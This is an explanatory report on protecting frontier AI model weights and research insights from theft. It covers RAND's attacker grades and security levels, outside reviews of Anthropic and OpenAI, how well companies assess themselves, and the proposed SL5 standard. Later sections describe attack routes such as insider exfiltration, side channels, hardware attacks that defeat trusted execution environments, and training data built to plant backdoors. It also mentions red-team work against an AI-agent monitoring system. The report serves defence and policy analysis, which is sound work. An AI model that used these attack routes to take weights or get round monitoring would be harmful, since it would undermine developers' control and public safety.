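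The experts mostly agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about the defences at SL1 and SL2. They disagreed much more about state attackers. Some thought SL3 would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system would do much to stop an OC5 operation. The lower levels are therefore a fairly reliable guide, but SL4 and SL5 are better read as serious, untested proposals.

If the scores for states are wrong, they are probably too low. Many of the national security experts said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also reuse tools, so the cost of developing an attack from scratch overstates the cost of their next one. And RAND mostly assumed that the attacker was a foreign government working in secret. A developer would have a harder time defending against its own government if that government were willing to use its powers against it.

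The most important gap is that the scores don't show how far the chance of a successful attack falls at SL3 or SL4, because they describe attacks on a company at SL1. RAND also gives no number for "likely". The invented developer Larkspur could have used the levels to check for missing defences, but it would have had to make its own estimate of *p*, the chance that a hacking group has stolen its weights, because the table doesn't provide one.

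### Whether averages hide the weakest route

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), by the American security think tank CNAS, repeats an old observation about hacking that defenders have to secure everything, while attackers need to succeed only once. Any single grade for a company's security might hide this imbalance. For example, if nine routes to the weights each give an attacker a 1% chance of success and a neglected tenth gives a 50% chance, the average is about 6%, but an attacker who finds the tenth route has a 50% chance.

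This objection mostly doesn't apply to RAND's levels, because they aren't averages. RAND's researchers state that extra spending on one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another, and the benchmarks list defences against all of them. A company with SL4 software and SL2 background checks should call itself SL2. An assessment can still mislead when people reduce it to one number. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* puts both companies "at or just below level three", which could mean a dozen small shortcomings or one serious gap.

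The objection is more serious for the rule for assigning defences, which treats a score of 1 as negligible although it can mean a chance of nearly 20%. If an attack has a 15% chance of working and attackers make five independent attempts, they will succeed at least once 56% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵). RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds but doesn't account for this in the levels. The rule can also overstate the risk, since a theft that needs three steps, each with a 70% chance, works only 34% of the time. The scores don't show which effect is larger, because RAND assessed each vector separately and left out attackers' skill at combining them.

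### Whether AI has made the grades out of date

RAND expected some of its scores to become outdated, and it put asterisks on seven attack vectors that it thought could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark zero-days, but models such as OpenAI's Astra can now find them. The 2024 table gives a lone amateur at most a 20% chance of finding and using one.

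Other evidence from 2026 supports this. The AI policy think tank IAPS warns in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* of a "discovery boom" as models find flaws that have built up over years. Publishing a fix may also help attackers for a while, because it reveals the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking AI away from malicious users.

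AI may not help all grades equally. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies risk models to attackers at different OC grades. One of its measures, volume uplift, compares the number of attacks with and without AI:

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × attackers, without AI)

The largest increases were for phishing at OC1 and data breaches at OC2, while the models showed a decrease for espionage at OC5 with the AI of the time. This fits the idea that AI mainly strengthens weaker attackers, although attacks can become more frequent without becoming better. The work dates from December 2025, before Fable 5 and Astra.

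The definitions remain more reliable than the scores. An OC3 operation is one "comparable to" the work of ten experienced professionals, so a lone hacker who reaches that standard with AI is running an OC3 operation, whatever it costs. SL3 is still the right level of protection against such an operation, but far more people may be able to mount one. A developer who assumes that an attacker with $10,000 can only do what $10,000 bought in 2024 will choose too low a security level.

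AI is less likely to raise a small group to OC4, because it can write an exploit or a convincing email but can't provide legal cover, access to a country's telephone network, or an agent who has spent five years building a career. It will probably narrow the differences in capability among the lower grades, but narrow the gap between those grades and states mainly in hacking.

Insiders may be the exception, because they have access but usually lack hacking skill, and AI can supply some of it. SL3 includes defences against both gangs and insiders, but someone with an employee's access and a gang's technical ability would be harder to defend against than either.

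*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply from the original team. It reproduces the five OC definitions unchanged, including the budgets. Nevo and one co-author from the original report worked on it, so they presumably still find the grades usable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026) also cites the five tiers, and finds no standard way to analyse the attackers behind both cyber misuse and misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For now the grades have no obvious replacement, and a developer can keep using them as long as it redoes the scores.

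### Secrets that people carry in their heads

SL4's hardware limits can stop an engineer from taking out a terabyte of data, but the engineer can still tell an outsider how the company trained the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such know-how algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design ideas that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to select training data or a way to run a model on fewer chips.

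A stolen algorithmic insight may help a rival build a model similar to the closed one but without its safeguards, though it doesn't let anyone use the closed model itself. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a good idea can replace a lot of hardware. It could also improve every later model the rival trains. The rival would still need chips, data and engineers, whereas stolen weights are useful almost immediately.

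Most defences for weights depend on the files being large and stored in few places. Insights can be tiny, even when they are important. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Many employees also need insights for their work, and these turn up in code, meeting notes, slides, chat messages and people's memories, so a company can't lock them all in one server room.

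The team consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in May 2025, and identified 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including questioning people without their realising it, learning from former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts judged several vectors feasible even for OC1 attackers, because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

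Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which are matched to the same attackers as RAND's levels and add to the defences for weights. ISL1 adds little to ordinary good practice. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 divides this research into formal compartments, each with a list of people allowed access. New staff are also screened, and software monitors for unusual behaviour.

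The upper levels restrict employees' private lives as well as their work. ISL4 includes rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and planting false information to trace leaks. At ISL5, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or works remotely on the insights, and some staff might live on site. Separating the compartments would hinder AI research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different teams. The experts generally agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about when the expense was justified. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted the value of soundproofed and shielded rooms, which most experts from intelligence work considered essential against states.

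A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. That could be sensible for preventing misuse in the near term, but it would do much less to stop a well-equipped state from learning how to build its own model.

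## Anthropic and OpenAI measured against the scale

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. A company at SL3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and most insiders but has no reliable defence against a capable state. The reviewers warned of catastrophic misuse if someone stole the companies' most advanced models. As ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explains, the main worry is theft of the weights, not customers' chats.

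### What is known about the reviews

The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. It is unclear whether RAND saw more of OpenAI's systems. Faisal doesn't describe any evidence behind either rating, such as documents, interviews or attempted break-ins, or list which SL3 requirements the companies missed. Reuters could not independently verify the story and got no immediate answer from either company.

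Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the White House's National Security Council and has examined security at both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. These are roughly the measures RAND lists for SL4 and SL5, and they could slow the companies' work on new models. Rosen also wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

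Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, was more critical. She sees a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on security, and thinks the government should require them to do much more. Anthropic doesn't oppose requirements in principle. In its June 2026 policy framework, the company proposed that frontier developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on them (Anthropic, 2026).

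The rating also doesn't indicate how serious the shortfall is. Having a security team a few people smaller than recommended would hardly help a thief, but still letting dozens of engineers copy the weight files would.

Other outsiders have reached similar estimates. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, and the forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most of them at SL2 or SL3. Outsiders probably rely on mostly the same public information, so their agreement adds only a little evidence. Anthropic's publications about itself are better evidence.

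### What Anthropic says about itself

Anthropic protects its more dangerous models under its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the standard aims for safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse and weights that are "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft.

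Three kinds of attacker are explicitly out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack techniques or by compromising an insider;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing;
- "sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights, regardless of skill. A research engineer who takes a bribe could therefore be out of scope simply because of their job. SL3 is meant to stop most insiders, so Anthropic was aiming below SL3 on this point. This supports Rosen's judgement, and readers can see it without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

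The February report also describes ten notable security controls, some of which would be useful against almost any thief. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and lets only approved software run on staff computers. It makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, and it rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even if the login details are valid. Several of these controls resemble RAND's requirements for SL2 and SL3. But a list of controls doesn't show how many people can get around each one, and Anthropic withheld some details of its two-person rule for public safety reasons.

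Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the report's appendix on weight security, in which sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days are still out of scope. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. According to Faisal, it also says it is investing heavily to be able to stop them. The August report also includes the list of ten controls, but this time Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

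Anthropic gives three reasons why protecting the weights will get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Models are improving faster than defences. And as Anthropic blocks other ways of getting a model's abilities, for instance with stricter customer checks and measures against distillation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The third reason is a problem for any plan to prevent misuse that relies on API-only access, because better API safeguards give attackers more reason to steal the weights.

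### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed this protection. At the time, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, set broad goals and listed the controls that each level required. The ASL-3 standard already excluded state programmes that targeted the company. Shortly before the release, Anthropic narrowed the standard to also exclude employees with access to systems that process the weights.

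Version 3 of the policy, in force by the February 2026 report, kept the levels and goals but dropped the lists of required controls, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid". A fixed list can indeed force a security team to maintain a control that no longer matters while a new attack goes unanswered. But outsiders can check whether a company has a particular control much more easily than whether it has met a goal like protecting weights against "most attackers".

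In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic promises that its protections will stay at least as rigorous as they are today. It also says that it can't assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", since attackers keep adapting. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise while its weights become easier to steal, if attackers improve and its defences stay the same.

The February report also makes recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should show that theft of the weights won't make individuals and small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This requires precautions against "opportunistic theft", and Anthropic judges that it meets the standard. If a model could help well-resourced teams create new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19,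 Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. In February it believed that its models lacked this ability.

Anthropic's promise for its own models is weaker than its recommendation for the industry. If one of its models reaches the higher threshold, the Roadmap commits the company to protections "at least as strong" as its current ASL-3 ones, extended to more kinds of use. That wording permits SL4 but doesn't require it, so Anthropic hasn't promised to follow the industry recommendation unilaterally.

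Anthropic's Roadmap sets dated goals. By 1 January 2027, the company wants central records of all its critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of theft or sabotage. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements meant to harden its systems against attempts to compromise its weights or training. In October 2026, it added goals for physical security at data centres and for the security of the machines it runs itself.

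In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, but had done less on the accompanying physical protection. It now plans to move some systems that run models into isolated environments "in the near future".

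Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields that include weapons development. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for the main hardening work is several months later, in July, so a state would have good reason to attack before that.

### OpenAI and the other developers

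OpenAI recognized early that theft could lead to misuse. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, it promised that once a model posed high risk before safeguards, it would harden its security to prevent anyone from bypassing the safeguards by stealing the model. The April 2025 version required security controls before OpenAI deployed a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. At the next level, "Critical", it also required them during development, and OpenAI was to halt further work until it had specified what adequate safeguards and security would be. The framework described many kinds of security controls but didn't commit OpenAI to any RAND level.

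Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A delay gives staff time to improve the classifiers and defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't protect the checkpoints already on OpenAI's servers. The stricter isolation and encryption that OpenAI later listed for Astra therefore matter more against theft than the release date.

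Google DeepMind has been more specific. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended a RAND level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for models that could substantially help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. SL2 is a low bar for mass-casualty weapons, since it isn't meant to stop insiders or states. But because the framework names a level, outsiders can see what the company is aiming for and disagree with it.

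In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. In August 2025, xAI said its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. None of the five companies promised in these documents that a capable state could not steal the models the company was already running.

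### What each kind of assessment can establish

Anthropic's objection to the December reviews raises a fair question about method. A company assessing itself has the best access, because its staff can read every log, test every control and ask colleagues which rules people ignore. But they may miss problems nobody has thought to check for, and the company decides how much to publish.

Anthropic's experience illustrates the first problem. In February 2026 it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, partly because classifiers blocked dangerous answers. It said exemptions from the classifiers covered a few hundred people, apart from a large life sciences customer and government users with security clearances. In August it disclosed that its blocking classifiers had not run on traffic from data-labelling contractors between May 2025 and April 2026,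 as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts. About 50,000 people had this kind of access. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging of anything they would have flagged.

A later review of the stored conversations found no sign of worrying misuse, but Anthropic still raised its risk rating for the earlier period. The February assessment may have been made in good faith, but it was wrong about how widely one of its main safeguards applied. A claim about who can access the weights could be wrong in the same way.

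Anthropic's admission that it can't stop state attackers is credible because the company had little to gain from making it. Its belief that most other attackers would find theft very difficult reflects well on the company, so it deserves more scrutiny.

An outside reviewer has less reason to flatter the company but may see much less. Without internal access, RAND could have studied published policies, spoken to current and former employees, and looked at systems exposed to the internet. That can be enough to show that a company doesn't aim to stop a certain attacker, but not whether an egress limit works or how many copies of the weights exist. If RAND had only this evidence, "not SL4" is a much safer conclusion than "just below SL3".

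Interviews can fill some of the gaps. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, and found that some leading labs had very poor protection against espionage. Insiders know about shortcuts that never appear in policy documents, although those unhappy with a company's security are probably the most willing to talk about it.

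Giving outsiders real access works better. A staff member of the research group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The exercise covered the monitoring of AI agents, not the storage of weights, but the same approach could work for both. Anthropic says it has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access, and plans to publish a policy proposal on them by 15 December 2026. An external review of the August report would have been simpler. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but did not, and argues that it should do so next time.

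Certification is another kind of outside review. Anthropic says it has tried to align its security programme broadly with standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Auditors for these standards check that a company has sensible procedures and follows them. The audits aren't designed to establish whether those procedures would stop an intelligence service, so a company can pass and still be easy for one to breach.

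A penetration test can give better evidence about a company's security than opinion does, because testers who get in prove that a route existed. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. A state has far more resources than a small team with an AI model, so the break-in reflects badly on OpenAI's defences at the time. But attackers who get into a company's systems must still get further to reach its weights, and a single break-in isn't enough to place the company on RAND's scale.

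A failed attempt proves less than a successful one. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has a hole a criminal gang could use, and testers would find such a hole 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the hole exists falls to 29%. Suppose there is also a 50% chance of a hole that only a state could use, which the same testers would find 10% of the time. After a clean test, that chance is still 47%. A company can therefore truthfully report a clean test and remain open to attack by a state.

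To judge whether a company is at SL3, a reviewer would need internal records, an independent check of them, and testers who start with an employee's access. SL4 would be harder to confirm because few testers outside government know how the best state hackers work.

### Whether a company may leave states out

Anthropic sells access to its ASL-3 models although their protection doesn't extend to capable states. The best defence of this is that if only states can steal the models, leaving them out may add little risk, because they have the least use for what they would steal. The February report's main concern with known biological weapons is an individual or small group with limited resources, who might need weeks or months of guidance. A government with its own laboratories and virologists gains much less from the same guidance.

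The argument fails if the thief passes the weights on. States have lost control of dangerous tools before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the U.S. National Security Agency. A month later the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across Britain. A stolen model could leak the same way, or a government could give it to an allied group.

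One threat variant in Anthropic's February report is an attacker who steals the weights and makes a version without safeguards relatively widely available. Anthropic calls this unlikely because the weights are hard to steal and the thief would have to make the model generally available without Anthropic noticing and acting to shut it down.

Neither reason is strong against a state. Anthropic's confidence about theft covers only most attackers, and this variant needs just one thief, who could be among those it excludes. The variant also doesn't require the model to become generally available. A government could give it to three groups that kept quiet, and Anthropic might never find out. Even if a copy appeared publicly, Anthropic could ask websites to remove it but couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

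A state has reasons to keep a stolen model to itself, since a leak might alert the developer to the theft and give rivals the same advantage. A leak would also do less damage once open-weight models catch up, so the relevant risk is a leak while the stolen model is still well ahead of them.

That chance can be small and still matter. Suppose a state has a 20% chance of stealing a model, and a stolen copy has a 10% chance of reaching dangerous users while the model is new. The chance of both is 2%. Call this *q*, and let *r* be the share of possible harm that gets past the safeguards on the API. If an unguarded copy allows all of the harm, the expected share that remains is

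(1 − *q*) × *r* + *q*

With safeguards that stop 95% of the harm, *r* is 5% and the total is 6.9%, of which leaked weights account for less than a third. If the developer improves its safeguards tenfold, *r* drops to 0.5%, but the total drops only to about 2.5%, and leaked weights account for four-fifths of it. These figures are made up, and the real chances could be far lower. But a developer that keeps improving its classifiers without accounting for state attackers will eventually be reducing the smaller part of the risk.

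The claim that states need the model less also depends on the kind of harm. It is fairly convincing for known biological weapons but fails for new ones. Anthropic's own threat model for new weapons concerns moderately well-resourced programmes and refers to credible evidence that secret programmes exist. In that case, a state could both steal the model and use it. Anthropic's assurance about new weapons rests on its models not being capable enough, and in August it still rated the risk as low but with substantial uncertainty.

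States have an obvious use for models that can hack. They already employ skilled hackers, but never enough of them, and a model that works around the clock could let the same team attack many more targets. Modelling from December 2025 gives some support to the opposite view, since it showed no increase in espionage at OC5, but it predates Fable 5 and Astra. Anthropic's risk reports don't include offensive hacking among their four core threat models. Mowshowitz understands the argument that hacking may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but he finds the omission odd and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with the threat in practice. The omission also makes it easier for Anthropic to leave states out of the reports, because it never has to estimate what a state hacking group would do with the weights.

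A more practical argument for deploying the model starts from the competition. If no frontier developer can stop a top state attacker, a company that waits until it can will lose its place to competitors who don't wait, and the world may be no safer. This could justify deployment, but it doesn't lower the risk, and a company that has barely tried to improve its security could make the same argument equally well.

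The term "out of scope" causes some confusion because it is used for both security controls and risk assessments. A security team can reasonably leave states off the list of attackers its current controls should stop if it doesn't expect to stop them. But the company's risk assessment should then include a realistic chance that a state will get the weights, and some chance that other people will then get them too.

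## The SL5 standard for stopping top-priority state attacks

In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft of a plan for achieving it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort begun in March 2025 whose goal is for frontier AI companies to be able to withstand top state attackers by 2028 or 2029. The June web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls in 10 families.

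About 100 engineers and security specialists contribute to the Task Force's technical work. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), though none of the three necessarily endorses the whole draft. The acknowledgements also include two people from Irregular, a firm that tests AI companies' defences. Both disclosed in another paper that wider security standards could bring Irregular more business.

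The draft assumes an attacker at OC5, RAND's highest grade. It is meant mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research without human help. Such a company would increasingly make its money by using the models internally, so it could better afford to keep them off the internet. The SL5 network has no outside connections and no systems that the public can reach. A model that exists only on that network can't be sold through an API, so SL5 as drafted would mostly replace API-only access with no outside access.

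### An overlay on NIST's controls

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations commonly use. An overlay keeps NIST's text, fills in its blanks and adds guidance. For example, NIST lets organisations choose where to install access control vestibules, which are small spaces between two interlocking doors that stop people from following someone in. The SL5 standard requires vestibules at every entrance and exit of the rooms that hold protected systems.

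Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because NIST's catalogue is well tested, many companies already apply it, and readers can see at once what SL5 adds. The 43 controls are therefore only part of what a company would need. The team plans to build the full version on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security requirements for cloud systems that handle secret information.

| Family | Controls | What they cover |
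|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two-person approval, quarantine and screening of outside data |
| Configuration management | 1 | Approved software only |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips that prove their identity |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Escorts, vestibules, shielding |
| Program management | 1 | An insider-threat programme |
| Personnel security | 3 | Job sensitivity levels, vetting, access agreements |
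| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security terms in contracts, testing, screening of outside developers |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Supplier checks, tampering, counterfeit parts |
| System and communications protection | 11 | Isolated networks, egress limits, encryption |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Malicious inputs, secure start-up, signed code |

The controls vary a good deal in detail, and ten mostly refer readers to existing NIST guidance on supply chains. The SL5 standard also lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify its buildings, but says it is unclear how much assurance this gives compared with government approval.

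This first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce because these take years to prepare. Shielding, for example, is hard to add to a finished building. Chip designers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so customers who ask for them once the chips are on sale have to wait for a later generation. The Task Force wants companies to do this work now so that they can meet SL5 within six months of deciding to.

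### What the controls stop and what they cost

The ban on outside connections stops an attacker from breaking in over the internet, even with a large stock of zero-days. Within the SL5 network, the weights stay in more isolated weight enclaves, each in a single facility. Direct network links between enclaves are banned, so any transfer above the egress limit must be made on encrypted drives. This could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. One speculative workaround is for staff to carry each day's updates between sites, which would be slow.

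Only tested and signed code may run inside an enclave. This blocks malware and stops an employee from running a short script to copy the weights. But researchers could no longer type a command and immediately see how the model responds. Someone studying the model's internals would have to write the code elsewhere, wait for colleagues to test and sign it, and repeat the process to fix a typo. The rules are looser outside the enclaves, where AI models can run experiments in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

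At least two authorized people must be present in the protected rooms at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance, including repair technicians, needs an escort. These rules would greatly limit what a bribed engineer could do, but they add to the company's wage bill, and vetting people takes time. Candidates fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the U.S. government's, and the company rechecks its most trusted staff every 13 months. However, a company can use only records that the law opens to private employers, and a trained spy may have a clean record. Thiergart and colleagues therefore leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough without government help.

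To protect against side-channel attacks, the standard requires systems that process protected models to sit in racks that weaken their stray radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Staff can't use wireless devices or join video calls in the protected rooms. These measures make construction expensive and daily work less convenient. Their main purpose is to keep spies from picking up the key that decrypts the weights.

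Connections between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case a state has found or planted a flaw in one of them. If each product had a 5% chance of such a flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be 0.25%. But a state can deliberately target both suppliers. The second device is cheap compared with a shielded building, although the link goes down if either device fails. It is unclear whether any number of these devices would make a long-distance link safe.

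SL5 requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for hidden attacks, such as training examples that plant a backdoor in the model. According to the paper, even the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The process would therefore delay every incoming dataset and provide only partial protection.

### Confidential computing and its limits

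A chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and confidential computing is meant to protect them during that step. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's chips. The hardware sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's main operating system never receives. It also produces a signed report of the software it has loaded. In a step called attestation, the developer can check this report before sending the key that decrypts the weights. A hacker who takes over the server's operating system should see only encrypted data.

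The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important AI security measure. OpenAI is working on it with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. Confidential computing could also let a developer run a closed model on a customer's own servers without handing over the weights.

In 2025, a team led by KU Leuven showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections and extract sensitive information with a device that cost less than 50 euros. Soon afterwards, a second attack, *TEE.fail*, worked against newer memory and undermined the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. It required control of the server's operating system as well as physical access, but a dishonest data centre operator could have both.

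AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its technology was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) also considers them out of scope. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that such technology is supposed to guard against physical access. The chipmakers' position may be acceptable for a customer who mainly fears remote hackers, but not for a developer worried about states, since RAND expects operations at OC4 and above to include specialists in physical break-ins.

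A fix may take a long time. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that it would require changing the encryption hardware inside processors, and concludes that waiting for this isn't realistic. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract a basic secret from an older generation of AMD processors.

Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the main processor's TEE, so a weakness there can also expose the AI chip. They want AI chips that isolate their own memory and resist tampering even if the rest of the server is compromised. Until such chips are available, a company has to compensate with guards and locked rooms, which is a strong argument for the expensive buildings the standard calls for.

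### Hardware that never releases the weights

Banks keep important cryptographic keys in devices that use the keys but never reveal them. Gekker and colleagues propose a similar device for AI, the secure weight module. The developer would load the weights once into a store that the device can't overwrite. The device would take in questions and return answers, but its hardware would have no command for reading the weights. If someone tried to open the device, it would erase its secrets.

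A TEE depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and very few functions, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that its most important protections work. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%. They cite estimates that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the full module to be several years from production.

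The proposed chip runs finished models but can't train them. A developer would still need other copies for training and research, and thieves would probably go after those instead. The chip's outputs would also reveal something about the model, so distillation would still be possible.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two other approaches. One ties a model to the tiny physical quirks of a particular chip, so the weights work correctly only on that chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the silicon. The weights would then be hard to copy from the finished chip, but the developer couldn't update the model, and a spy at the chip factory might be able to steal the design.

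### Whether anyone can keep out a determined state

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's Sella Nevo argues that the United States should try to reach SL5 through a two-to-three-year national effort led from the White House. Nevo expects companies to invest too little on their own because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind its competitors. Under the proposal, the government would share or license some of its anti-tamper technology, and the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter.

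Nevo also wants government-owned SL5 data centres that companies would help run, much as contractors do at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The first would be small prototypes that could run models but not pre-train them. The full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) also want the federal government to treat the security of AI companies as a national security responsibility.

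Sceptics doubt that these measures would keep the weights from a top-priority state operation for even two years. Weights are harder to isolate than a secret document in a safe, because many chips have to read them all day while engineers keep changing the systems around them. Intelligence agencies have decades of practice at isolation and still lose secrets, as the NSA did when the Shadow Brokers published its hacking tools. Sceptics also expect companies to replace the most inconvenient measures with weaker ones and call them equivalent, which is a reasonable worry when a company can certify its own buildings.

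Supporters can reply that SL5 doesn't have to be perfect. RAND and the SL5 standard claim only that SL5 could plausibly stop such attackers. Thiergart (2025) said in the talk *Security* that companies could at least make attacks much more expensive. A model's secrecy also matters less once others can download a similar model, which has recently taken less than a year.

Suppose SL5 gives a company an 85% chance of keeping its weights from one state for two years. Against three states acting independently, the chance falls to 61% (0.85³). If the company needs to protect the model for only nine months and the risk is constant over time, the chance against all three is 83%. That is far from safe, but it could be a big improvement on today's defences. The real figures could be much worse, and companies can't easily check, because commercial testers can't fully imitate an OC5 operation. Nevo's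 quarterly exercises would provide some of the missing evidence, and would be worth doing even if the government never built an SL5 data centre.

In a forum exchange, jesse__ objected that locking up the weights is futile if attackers can still learn from the model's answers. The user luiscosio, apparently the Luis Cosio who co-wrote the standard, replied that the work is partly moving away from assuming API use will always be unrestricted. The group is prototyping gateways that let only a little data through. This answers the objection for a few trusted users, but not for a product with millions of customers.

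### The price of isolation

Even Thiergart, the standard's lead author, accepts that government-style secrecy would hurt AI companies. Thiergart said that extreme separation of information would reduce productivity too much, that U.S. security clearances take too long, and that few engineers would want to move to a data centre in the desert. Many of the companies' technical staff aren't U.S. citizens and can't simply be replaced. Thiergart also listed as an open question whether companies could keep running models for users at all under SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels of protection for research secrets to disrupt daily work even more than protecting weights does.

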